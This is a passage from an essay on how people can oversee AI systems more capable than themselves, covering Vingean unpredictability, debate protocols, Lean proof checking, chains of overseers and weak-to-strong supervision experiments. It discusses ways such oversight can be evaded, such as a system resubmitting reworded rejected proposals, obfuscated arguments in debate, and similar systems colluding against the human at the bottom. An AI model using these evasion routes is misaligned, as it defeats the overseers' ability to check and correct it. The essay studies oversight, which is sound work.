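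Understanding and influence can decline together in this way, but people can also lose influence while their understanding improves. The bank could explain each decision so clearly that customers understood its decisions better than they ever understood the loan officers', and still ignore their complaints. Kulveit and colleagues are mainly concerned with influence, and their argument would hold even if every institution were transparent. Still, people who cannot follow what an institution does will find it harder to notice that they are losing control of it.

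One objection is that people would still own the firms and elect the governments, so if the AI systems reliably did what owners and voters wanted, people could tell them to protect human influence. Kulveit and colleagues' reply relies largely on competition. A firm that keeps people in its decisions may lose business to one that doesn't, and a government may hesitate to restrain its own firms while its rivals do not. This reply is reasonable, but it depends on how much human involvement costs. Societies have banned child labour and limited working hours in spite of competition, usually through laws that applied to all firms. Such limits are harder to agree on between countries.

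Past experience with machines also seems to count against the argument, since machines replaced most farm workers in rich countries and those workers' descendants did not lose the vote. A defender would reply that they moved into factories and offices, where employers and governments needed them just as much. The argument is about a situation in which there is no other work left to move into, so history is only a partial comparison.

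Oil states are perhaps the closest example of a state that does not need its citizens. A government that earns its income from oil depends less on taxpayers, and many such governments are unresponsive to their citizens. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one since, which suggests that institutions set up while people are still needed can last for some time afterwards. Norway still needs its citizens to staff hospitals, teach in schools and run the oil fields, so we cannot learn from it what would happen in a state that did not need its citizens at all.

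## Predicting an agent more capable than oneself

The bank's directors still control the AI system that replaced the loan officers, so it does not govern or contain them. Its decisions may still baffle a director because it judges loans better than she does. This suggests another argument for opacity, based on capability rather than position in the hierarchy, which is that nobody can predict an agent cleverer than herself.

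### A better player's moves

The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge ran into this problem when he wanted to write about the first human with amplified intelligence. He submitted such a story to the editor John Campbell, whose rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, drew a general argument from Vinge's remarks. *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry on the AI reference site Arbital, applies it to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's exact move in every position could play as well as Deep Blue by making the predicted moves. Deep Blue's programmers could not play that well, so they could not have predicted all its moves.

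One objection, in Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, is that a programmer could work through Deep Blue's calculations on paper. Deep Blue examined roughly 200 million positions a second. At one position a second, without stopping, the programmer would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its calculations, and over 1,100 years for a move that took it three minutes. She would then play as well as Deep Blue, so the argument holds, but only for a predictor who has to answer in a reasonable time.

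The argument also allows that a person can predict most of a better player's moves and remain a much weaker player. A beginner can predict that Deep Blue will recapture a queen. Someone who predicted 95% of its moves, with each prediction independent of the others, would get all forty moves of a game right only about one time in eight, and a single bad move can lose a game.

The argument also does not show that the better player can predict the weaker one. A grandmaster may have no idea which blunder a novice will make.

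### Knowing the result but not the moves

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. If one player's rating is d points higher than the other's, her expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

As a chess player improves relative to her opponent, a spectator becomes more certain that she will win, even though her moves become harder to predict. In the Elo rating system, a win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0, so equal players each have an expected score of 0.5. A lead of 400 points raises the stronger player's expected score to about 0.91, and a lead of 800 raises it to about 0.99. If we ignore draws, uncertainty about who will win falls from one bit for equal players to 0.44 bits at 400 points and 0.08 bits at 800.

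Arbital uses an imagined player called RandomBlue to show that a spectator's knowledge of Deep Blue's aim and skill is separate from her forecast of its moves. The spectator gives each of Deep Blue's possible moves a probability, and RandomBlue picks its move at random using those probabilities. Her forecast of the next move is the same for both players, but she expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. If Deep Blue makes a move to which she gave a 1% chance, she concludes that she missed something, but if RandomBlue makes the same move, she concludes that it is a blunder.

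To predict the outcome, an observer has to know the more capable agent's aim. Elo ratings predict chess results because both players are trying to win. If IBM had secretly programmed Deep Blue to lose, its skill would have made a loss more likely. If we know that an agent is very capable but not what it wants, we can predict only that it will probably achieve its aim.

Arbital's partial answer is that we can recognise an agent's competence without knowing its goal. Someone who found an alien machine with superconducting cables could infer that the cables carried power efficiently, but not whether the machine was a hospital or a weapon.

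The argument fails in simple games. Two careful adults will always draw at noughts and crosses, and an opponent of unlimited intelligence could do no better against either of them. No player can gain an 800-point lead over someone who has solved the game. The moves may still be uncertain, since all nine opening squares lead to a draw with correct play, but that uncertainty does not come from a difference in skill.

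Some jobs are simple in the same way. If the office manager's only aim is to stop the pipes of an empty building from freezing as cheaply as possible, even the cleverest manager will choose the lowest safe setting on the dial, and the tenant can work that out too. A more capable agent is harder to predict only when the task lets it use its extra capability.

### Yampolskiy's impossibility claims

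The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, turns Vinge's point into a claim about every superintelligence, which he defines as a system smarter than any person. He claims that we cannot "precisely and consistently predict" its specific actions, even if we know its final goals. His proof has four steps:

1. Suppose that a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
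2. She could then make the same decisions herself.
3. She would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence.
4. This contradicts the definition, so no person can predict its decisions.

The third step is doubtful. A chess cheat who hears an engine's moves through an earpiece knows every move in advance and plays as well as the engine, but without the earpiece he plays no better than before. Similarly, if a superintelligence published its plans each morning and kept to them, anyone who read them could predict what it would do that day without being as smart as it is.

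Yampolskiy could reply that the system, not the person, has then made the prediction. That is fair, but his conclusion then applies only to people who have to work out the system's decisions for themselves. In practice, people's ability to predict those decisions would also depend on what the system tells them and whether it is honest. These are questions of access, like the thermostat's missing wires.

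The proof's first step also assumes that the person predicts everything. Yampolskiy accepts that forecasts better than chance remain possible, and he quotes people who expect a lot from them. The physicist Michael Nielsen points out that the laws of physics exclude some futures. The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks the values of a superintelligence's makers might largely determine what the world becomes, so we could predict the outcome from those values. Nielsen's suggestion is safer, because Bostrom's assumes that the makers succeed in giving the system the intended values.

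In a second paper, *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Yampolskiy claims that advanced AIs would be unable to explain some of their decisions accurately, and that people would not understand some of the explanations the AIs did give. Both claims are easy to accept because they cover only some decisions and some explanations. Most cyclists cannot explain how they keep their balance, and many patients cannot follow a surgeon's account of an operation. The second claim would be alarming if people could not understand the explanations of the most important decisions, or if no amount of teaching could help, but neither follows from it.

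### Predictions that a lower level cannot match

The 2025 essay *Third-order cognition as a model of superintelligence*, posted on the forum LessWrong, tries to define a level of thought above the human one. In its scheme, most fish and insects have first-order cognition, which covers perceiving, learning and acting. Humans and probably some other animals have second-order cognition, because they can also monitor their own thoughts. A third-order system would identify with a second-order being and exchange signals with it. It would also have "lower-order irreconcilability", meaning that the lower level may pick up signals from the higher one but can never form a coherent understanding of it.

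The essay proposes a test for this last property. The higher level should predict events at the lower level significantly better than the lower level can, for example by predicting a person's thought before she has it.

This test measures how well the higher level understands the lower one, but the claim is that the lower level cannot understand the higher one. A gym's entry records may predict a member's attendance next month better than she can, since people tend to be optimistic about exercise, yet she can understand the records. She could also match their prediction by reading them, in which case they fail the test, so the result depends on what she may use. If she may use only her own brain, a notebook can pass as a higher order of cognition. If she may use records, computers and other AI systems, it is hard to know in advance which predictions she could never match.

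The essay also states that a superintelligence's workings will be beyond our understanding "by definition". Under this definition, a system we understood would not count as a superintelligence, however capable it was, so the definition cannot be evidence that very capable systems will be incomprehensible.

Its example of a chimpanzee and a researcher is more persuasive. The chimpanzee can learn when the researcher brings food, but presumably it could never learn what a research grant is. The essay suggests that the two together might count as a third-order being. If people stood in the same relation to some future AI, patient explanation would not help them.

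### Whether people can understand anything explicable

The physicist David Deutsch denies that people could ever be in the chimpanzee's position. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people can understand anything that can be explained, given enough time and the right tools. Part of his argument comes from the theory of computation, which holds that a universal computer can carry out any computation that another computer can, if it has enough memory and time. If a person with pen and paper is universal, a machine can think faster and remember more, but it cannot have a kind of thought that people cannot have. People can also build instruments to make up for their slowness. Deutsch thinks the ability to create explanations separates people from chimpanzees, and that there is no higher threshold.

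Being able to carry out a computation does not guarantee understanding it. A clerk who knew nothing about chess could spend 1,100 years working through Deep Blue's calculations on paper, arrive at the right move and still not know why it was good. Deutsch's supporters could answer that understanding is also a computation, so the clerk could carry it out too. But even then, the clerk and her paper might form a system that understands chess without the clerk understanding it herself.

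Yampolskiy rejects the premise of universality. His *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence* claims that humans are not general intelligences, so there may be tasks we could not do however fast we thought. It is hard to see how an experiment could settle this, because someone who fails to understand something after ten years of study might have understood it with more time.

History gives Deutsch some support. Yampolskiy quotes an argument that people in the tenth century could not have foreseen the strategies available to people in the twentieth, although both had the same kind of brain. This is a good reason to expect surprises from a more capable agent, but people may come to understand what nobody could have foreseen, as with the search engine.

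Even if Deutsch is right, there may be systems that no living person understands. An explanation could take forty years to follow, which is too long for a director who must decide within a week.

### Limits for every predictor

Some things remain unpredictable even with unlimited time and the best tools. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) discuss chaotic systems, in which small uncertainties grow exponentially. Current weather simulations are useful for several days, but after about ten days their forecasts are worse than guesses based on past weather at the same place.

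AI Impacts, the research group that published their essay, gives pinball as another example. Each time the ball hits a disk, the uncertainty in its position grows about fivefold. After twelve bounces it has grown by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, so an error the size of an atom has become one the size of a disk. Measuring the ball five times more precisely would extend the forecast by only one bounce, and no instrument can get much more precise than the size of an atom.

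These limits apply to a superintelligence as much as to a person. Heninger and Johnson allow that it might find patterns that people have missed, and that the long-run statistics of many chaotic systems are predictable even when single events are not. But in a sufficiently chaotic system, the best possible forecaster may be only slightly better than a human. Greater skill then gives little advantage, as in noughts and crosses, though here the reason is that the task is too hard rather than too easy.

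Heninger and Johnson suggest that if chaos makes some human behaviour unpredictable, a superintelligence may find it harder to manipulate people. They admit that nobody knows whether the brain as a whole is chaotic in the relevant way. Even if it is, chaos is a serious obstacle mainly to long plans made in advance, and much less of one to an agent that can keep observing and correcting. A pinball player, for example, can keep the ball in play for minutes by watching it and using the flippers, without knowing where it will be twelve bounces later.

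### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Chess offers a small test of whether people can learn from a more capable system. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself, without any human games, but *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be recovered from its network. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero for concepts outside human chess knowledge and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

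They began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. AlphaZero represents each position internally as thousands of numbers. For each position, Schut and colleagues compared these numbers along the line of play that AlphaZero chose and along lines that it rejected. They defined a concept as a set of weights, v, with as many weights as possible equal to zero, such that

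v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step

Here z⁺ stands for the numbers along the chosen line and z⁻ for those along a rejected line. The concept is therefore something that AlphaZero's preferred plan has more of. (For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed.)

Schut and colleagues next tested whether each candidate concept could be taught. As the student, they used an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the finished version in positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. They kept a concept only if the student could learn it, and learned it faster from the chosen examples than from random positions. This stage, including the choice of a suitable student, removed 97.6% of the concepts. They then removed 27.1% of the remainder because patterns from human games could represent those concepts at least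 as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games.

The four grandmasters all held or had held world championship titles. Each first tried four puzzles on each of three or four concepts, then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's calculations, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody gave them a name or a verbal explanation for any concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

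| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. They improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. This error looks too small, because gains that vary this much across thirteen concepts imply a standard error of at least 0.3. If the correct value is close to 0.3, the average gain is still more than twice the error, but the evidence is weaker than the published figure suggests.

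In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved his bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to a different square, provoking Black to advance a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance exposed Black's king, which let White sacrifice the queen several moves later. After seeing the calculations, the grandmaster called the move "clever" and explained what the pawn's advance achieved. He had solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before seeing the calculations, and afterward he solved two of the four new ones.

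Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and mention that the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for stranger moves. A comparison group that studied unrelated AlphaZero games could have tested this, but the study included such a comparison only for the computer student. But the scores may also understate what the grandmasters learned. According to the preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), the players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their final answers but then chose another.

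The study is good evidence that people can learn some of what a superhuman system knows, at least in chess. It is much weaker evidence of how much of AlphaZero's knowledge they could learn, because Schut and colleagues selected concepts that another machine could learn and taught them to some of the best players in the world. Even after the lessons, the grandmasters missed more than half of AlphaZero's moves.

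### Predicting, understanding and checking

The grandmaster with the bishop could not predict AlphaZero's move, but he could understand it once he saw the reasons. The tenant could predict the dial but not explain it. Vinge's argument is only about prediction, and Deutsch's is only about understanding.

Checking a result is a third ability, and it may require neither of the others. Few people can quickly find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to make 8,051. But if a calculator gives 83 and 97, anyone who can do long multiplication can confirm the answer without knowing how the calculator found it. Checking therefore appeals to people who must oversee systems more capable than themselves.

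Someone can understand an explanation and still find its conclusion hard to check. The grandmaster could see why the bishop move weakened Black's king, but to confirm that it was the best move, he would have had to examine the alternatives, and AlphaZero does that far better than he can. The study did not require him to do this because it treated AlphaZero's choice as correct.

A tenth-century physician could not have predicted that a visitor from the twentieth century would treat an infected wound with penicillin, an extract of mould, and he might need years to understand her account of bacteria. But he could see within days whether the patient recovered. If she treated twenty patients and left twenty similar ones untreated, he could also judge whether the first recovery was luck. He would be much less likely to discover that the drug occasionally kills someone who is allergic to it, because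 a danger that affects one in many thousands is unlikely to appear among twenty patients.

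## What a less capable overseer needs

The tenth-century physician could judge penicillin by its results, but he might not have been able to stop his visitor from using it. An overseer has that power because her job is to keep another system within set limits. If that system is more capable than she is, she ranks above it in the control order but below it in the capability order. The bank's director is in this position once her AI system judges loans better than she does. The office manager, by contrast, ranks above his thermostat in both orders.

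Earlier results suggest what the director needs. Under Ashby's law, she can have far fewer possible actions than the AI system, because she only has to respond to differences that matter to her goals. By Vinge's argument, she cannot predict all its decisions, but she may not have to. The regulator theorems are stricter. If she wants to stop unlawful loans, her decisions must depend on whether a loan is unlawful, so she needs a way to identify those loans as well as the authority to refuse them.

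### One bit of action

The simplest power an overseer can have is a veto, which takes one bit per proposal. Suppose an AI system submits 1,000 proposals, of which 10 are harmful. The overseer catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly rejects 5% of the others. She rejects nearly 60 proposals, of which only nine are harmful, and approves one harmful proposal.

The entropy form of Ashby's law measures how much information the overseer lacks. Harmful proposals are rare, so the uncertainty about whether a given proposal is harmful is only about 0.08 bits. A choice between two actions can carry up to one bit, but her verdicts carry only about 0.03 bits of information on that question, so giving her more actions would not make up the difference.

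A second overseer with the same error rates might help, depending on how the two combine their verdicts. If their mistakes are independent, the averages are:

| Rule | Harmful proposals approved | Harmless proposals rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One overseer decides | 1 | 50 |
| Reject if either objects | 0.1 | 97 |
| Reject only if both object | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| Reject everything | 0 | 990 |

A second overseer is no better than the first if both learned the job from the same manual and miss the same problems.

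The 90% is also an average over some set of harmful proposals, and a capable system may find ones that are harder to recognise. It could also reword a rejected proposal and resubmit it. If each version has an independent 10% chance of approval, the chance that at least one of the first ten is approved is about 65%. An overseer who remembers earlier rejections can stop this by treating reworded versions as repeats.

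An overseer also needs enough time to judge each proposal. Someone with 1,000 proposals to read in an eight-hour day has 29 seconds for each. An overseer who approves everything just to finish has no effective variety, as *Reframing AI Loss of Control* uses the term.

### Selecting what will do the selecting

In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, Ashby (1956) thought that people could build machines to solve problems beyond their own intellect. He treats intelligence as the power to select appropriately, because producing possible answers is easy. He calculates that, in a suitable code, the colliding molecules in a cubic centimetre of air spell out a 13-symbol equation from trigonometry over a hundred thousand times a second. A doodling child might write it too, but would just as readily write a false one. His machine would therefore take possibilities from a random source and pass them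 through a device that selected the right one.

Ashby expected critics to object that such a device could select only what its designer had built it to select. He answered by dividing the selection into two stages. When he chooses which of two plumbers to call, he makes a one-bit choice. His secretary then finds that plumber's number among 50,000 in the directory, which is a choice of 15.6 bits. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, he considers a water bath that needs 100 corrections a day, or 36,500 one-bit choices a year. If someone can make a thermostat for the bath with 1,000 bits of selection, the gain over the year is about 36-fold. The law of requisite variety still holds, because the extra information comes from the bath itself, whose temperature reaches the thermostat without going through the maker.

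A built regulator can therefore have a larger capacity than its builder. Ashby hoped to use one to regulate society. We would specify conditions, such as fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and a minimum family income of £500 a year. The machine would keep changing the economy, much as the homeostat's switches changed its connections, and would have a "power of veto" over any arrangement that did not meet the conditions.

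But such a machine would stop at any stable arrangement that met the three conditions. It might settle on one in which the police no longer recorded violent crimes, or in which the unemployed were in prison and so not counted. A more powerful search makes this worse because it tries more arrangements that satisfy the test in ways nobody intended. The amplifier does the searching for the overseer, but she still has to know what a good answer looks like.

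### Amplifiers and attenuators

Stafford Beer's work on management started from the fact that a manager has much less variety than the firm, and the firm much less than its market. In *The Heart of Enterprise* (1979), he describes two ways to make up the difference. An attenuator reduces the variety that reaches the manager, as a monthly sales total does. An amplifier increases the variety of the manager's responses, as when 200 clerks apply a rule she wrote once.

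Beer's best-known attempt was a control system for Chile's nationalised industries in the early 1970s. Factories sent in daily figures, and a computer program flagged only significant changes. An alert went first to the factory concerned and moved up a level only if the factory failed to solve the problem in time.

An attenuator could help the overseer who has 1,000 proposals to review. If a program approves 900 that resemble earlier, harmless ones, she has nearly five minutes for each of the remaining 100. But if two of the ten harmful proposals are among the 900, she will never see them and can catch at most eight, one fewer than when she hurried through all 1,000. The filter is now part of the oversight, so someone has to check it too, perhaps by reading a random sample of what it approves.

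Recent work on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision, recommends something close to Beer's arrangement. *The CASE Framework* (2026) reports that practitioners expect human review to fail at the speed and scale of such agents, and want machines to absorb the variety while people set the boundaries and answer for the consequences. It also cites an argument from Ashby's law that a single audit is inadequate for a group of agents that choose their own paths. This seems right even without Ashby's law, because an audit cannot respond to paths the agents choose after it is finished.

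*The CASE Framework* states the law in its popular form and so leaves out buffering, which may be the help that requires least of a weak overseer. If an agent has no access to the bank's payment system, the director does not need a separate response to each way of stealing money through it. The restriction works like the tortoise's shell, but it also prevents the agent from making legitimate payments.

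*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* argues that engineers should check whether a regulator's communication channel is adequate before they try to improve its decisions. An overseer who sees only a one-line summary of each proposal may gain more from the full text than from a month's training. As *The CASE Framework* summarises Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, the people overseeing high-risk systems must be able to interpret them as well as intervene and override. A law that gives overseers the power to override a system cannot also give them the ability to interpret it.

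### Proofs that a machine can check

Mathematicians can sometimes check work they could not have produced. Lean is a programming language for writing theorems and proofs in such detail that a small program can check every step. The check requires no insight and is the same whether a student or a superintelligence wrote the proof.

In August 2026, OpenAI published ten results on problems that had been open for at least a decade. According to Quartz (2026), the Lean files did not contain "sorry", the word that Lean users put in place of a missing step. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that the system generated the arguments and that people helped prepare the manuscripts and the Lean proofs.

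A much larger release followed on 6 October, with 722 manuscripts from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems (The Indian Express, *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*). This time only about 42% of the main results had a Lean version (Infobae, *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos*, 2026). OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day and revised fourteen others. A wrong sign had invalidated a central argument and a construction used in two derived papers (Infobae, *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos*, 2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expected most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he was chiefly concerned about the majority that Lean had not checked.

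A Lean proof can settle whether a result is true even if nobody understands the argument. This may matter for some of these papers. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

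The check leaves other questions open. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field. Infobae reports that he thought only seven were relevant and that Lean had verified just one. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) notes that a Lean proof does not establish that a result is new or important. It also does not guarantee that the formal statement means what the reader thinks. Lean would accept a proof that every office warmer than 20 degrees and colder than 15 has a swimming pool, because no such office exists. A person still has to read the statement, which is usually much shorter than the proof.

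This last task is harder outside mathematics. The director might get a proof that her lending program never reads an applicant's religion from the form, but she could not get one that its decisions are fair until someone had defined fairness precisely enough to state in Lean. People would probably disagree about the definition.

### Setting two systems against each other

Where no proof is available, another AI system might do the checking. In United Nations University's *Rational Opacity* (2026), Tshilidzi Marwala argues that if AI is powerful enough to make important decisions, it is powerful enough to scrutinise them. That claim about ability is plausible, but the director then has to decide whether to trust the second system's verdict.

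Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a way round this in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). Two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a judge, and each is rewarded only for winning. The researchers hoped that false claims would be easier to expose than to defend.

Suppose one system, A, states the total of a million receipts, and the other, B, says the total is wrong. The judge cannot add up a million numbers, so she asks A for the total of each half and checks that they add up to the original total. If that total was wrong, at least one of the half totals must be wrong, and B points to it. A then divides that half in the same way. After 20 rounds they are arguing about a single receipt, which the judge can look up. If A was right, B will end up disputing a correct receipt and lose.

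The speed comes from halving. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* uses the same method to find one particular atom among about 10⁷³ in the visible universe. Examining a million atoms a second would be hopeless, but asking once a second which half of the remaining atoms contains the right one would take just over four minutes. Both methods need someone who can answer that question about the halves, and in the debate B does this.

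Irving and colleagues proved a more general result about a judge whose working time grows only as a fixed power of the length of the question. With a single adviser, she can settle the questions in the class NP, where every "yes" answer has a short proof that she can check. One example is whether a large number has a factor below some limit. With two debaters who play perfectly, she can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists think PSPACE is much larger than NP, although nobody has proved it.

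To show that White can force a win in a board game within forty moves, a single adviser would have to cover every reply that Black might make, and the number of possible games is enormous. In a debate, one system plays White and another plays Black. If White can force a win, White's player will win this game, and the judge only has to check that both players followed the rules.

The theorem requires perfect play, and a debater might need an impossible amount of computation to achieve it. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Christiano described a related difficulty, which they called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater presents an argument with, say, 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong, and neither side can find it. The honest debater may know the conclusion is false but can't show the judge where the argument fails. A judge who checks one step at random has one chance in a thousand of finding the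 mistake.

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras have since proposed two improvements. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), the honest debater needs only a reasonable amount of computation, even if its opponent uses vastly more. This works for questions the honest debater could answer by step-by-step computation of reasonable length, which may include consulting human judgement. Their *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) deals more directly with errors that are hard to locate. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller ones, and another, the estimator, gives each a probability without having to say which is false. The prover can then challenge any of these probabilities.

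If an argument has 1,000 steps, the estimator might give each step a 99.9% probability of being right. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them are right is only about 37%, so the honest side can cast doubt on the argument without finding the flaw. But if the right figure for each step were 99.99%, the chance would be about 90%. A difference too small for anyone to notice in a single step would therefore reverse the verdict. To avoid this, the 2025 proof assumes stability, meaning roughly that small changes in the probabilities do not change the answer. It is not known how many important questions meet this condition.

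All these results also assume that the judge answers the final, simple question correctly. A judge who prefers the more confident speaker could answer the question about the receipts incorrectly.

### A chain of overseers

An overseer could also supervise a slightly more capable system, which supervises a still more capable one, and so on. Aulin's law, that weak regulators need more levels, is a reason to try this, but each level adds a chance of failure.

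As an illustration, suppose the system at the top of the capability order is 800 Elo points above the human overseer. For each link of the chain, let the chance of successful oversight be

1 / (1 + 10^((gap − 400)/400))

where the gap is the difference in points between overseer and overseen. This formula is invented, not measured. It gives the overseer a 400-point advantage, on the assumption that checking is easier than doing, so she succeeds half the time against a system 400 points above her. Every link must hold, and we assume that the links succeed or fail independently.

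| Number of equal steps | Gap per step | Chance per step | Chance for the whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 400 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 200 | 0.76 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 100 | 0.85 | 0.27 |

A chain of four oversight steps works better than a single step, but extending it to eight makes it worse. An overseer fails about 9% of the time even when it is as capable as the system it oversees, so a very long chain almost always fails at some step.

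The result depends heavily on the 400-point advantage. Without it, a single step succeeds about 1% of the time, and dividing the gap into more steps lowers the success rate further. With an 800-point advantage, a single step succeeds half the time, already better than the best chain in the table, and four steps succeed about 88% of the time. If these figures are any guide, making the work easier to check, with proofs or better access, helps more than adding overseers.

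Every link in a chain must hold, so the chain is more reliable when its links tend to succeed together. Shared blind spots were harmful for the two overseers with vetoes because one was supposed to catch what the other missed. If the eight links always succeeded or failed together, the chain would work 85% of the time instead of 27%. But similar systems might also find it easier to collude against the person at the bottom, and the formula leaves that out.

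### Checking every possible program

Manuel Alfonseca, Manuel Cebrian and colleagues argue in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021) that some checking is impossible in principle. They rely on Alan Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose a checker could always determine whether running a given program on a given input would harm people.
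2. Take any program T and input, and write a new program that first runs T where it can do no damage, and then does something harmful.
3. The new program causes harm if and only if T eventually stops.
4. The checker would therefore determine whether T stops, for every T, which Turing proved impossible. So there is no such checker.

The proof is sound, but it has little to do with intelligence. Even a superintelligent checker would face the same difficulty with a new program that was unintelligent and only a few lines long.

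It also rules out only a checker that gives the right answer for every program. An overseer can use a checker that sometimes returns "don't know", and refuse to run any program that gets that result. Designers can also limit themselves to systems they can check. For example, a program that must finish within a million steps certainly stops, and an engineer can test every state of a simple heating controller. The drawback is that the overseer will reject some harmless and useful programs.

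A defender of the argument could say that people want a superintelligence because it can do almost anything, including writing and running new programs, and that a restricted system would lose to an unrestricted rival. This may be true, but it is a claim about competition that the theorem does not support.

The checker faces a harder problem because harm depends on more than the program. A letter refusing a loan might ruin one applicant and save another from a debt she could not repay, so the checker could not tell which letters do harm by inspecting the program alone. A designer can reduce this problem by limiting what the system can do. A system that can only submit proofs to Lean has few ways of hurting anyone, but it also cannot do other work, such as running a bank.

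## Experiments with overseers weaker than the system overseen

Lean checks a proof the same way whoever wrote it, but in most work the overseer is a judge who can make mistakes. Researchers study such judges using pairs of language models, which are programs trained to predict text and then to answer questions. The weaker model acts as the overseer and the stronger one as the system overseen. Researchers choose tasks whose answers they already know and hide those answers from the overseer, so that they can count what it misses.

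### Training on a weaker model's labels

Companies shape a language model partly by asking people to rate its answers and then training it on the ratings. If the model is more capable than the raters, some ratings will be wrong, and the model may learn the mistakes too. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this with a series of OpenAI's models, the largest of which had used about ten million times as much computation in training as the smallest. They trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples. They then trained a large model on those labels and, for comparison, trained another copy of it on the correct answers. Their measure was

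performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The supervisor's score is the small model's accuracy. The student's score is the accuracy of the large model trained on the small model's labels, and the ceiling is the accuracy of a copy of the large model trained on correct answers. If these are 60%, 70% and 80%, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor's score and the ceiling.

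| Task | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | almost none with the smallest supervisors, sometimes above 40% when the two models were close in size |
| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | usually about 10%, almost never above 20% |

The student outperformed its supervisor in nearly every case. Burns and colleagues suggest that a large model already has most of the knowledge a task requires, so the labels only need to show it which task to do. Similarly, a manager who sorts a few job applications badly may still convey to an experienced assistant what he is looking for. But the results were worst for predicting preferences, the task closest to how companies train chatbots.

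The students also copied some of their supervisors' errors. Burns and colleagues reduced the copying by rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradicted the labels. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, this raised the typical share recovered on the language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%. Passing the labels through two models of intermediate size helped in chess, but made little difference to the language questions and none to the preferences. A chain of overseers may therefore help with only some tasks.

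A weak supervisor could thus convey what the task was without being able to do it well. It could not have determined how well the student had learned, because only the experimenters had the correct answers. This matters because long training on weak labels can make a student worse. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) likewise concludes from a mathematical analysis that the strong model should avoid too much of this training. On the language questions, someone with the correct answers could have stopped the training at the best moment and recovered about 10 percentage points more of the gap than someone with only the weak labels.

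Burns and colleagues warn that their experiment may be easier than the real problem of supervising a superhuman model. Their large models were trained on a lot of text by people who could do these tasks, but no one has written superhuman answers to train a future model on. Such a model might also imitate human errors more easily than the large models imitated a small model's errors.

### Weak judges of debates

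In a debate, the overseer gets arguments as well as answers. In theory, this can achieve a great deal if the debaters play perfectly and the judge is reliable. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate with ordinary language models that had no special training in it. They took 128 questions from each of nine collections and gave each question two possible answers. Two copies of Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and the same model or a weaker one judged. For comparison, some judges answered alone, while others questioned a single "consultant", which the experimenters told to defend the wrong answer in half the cases.

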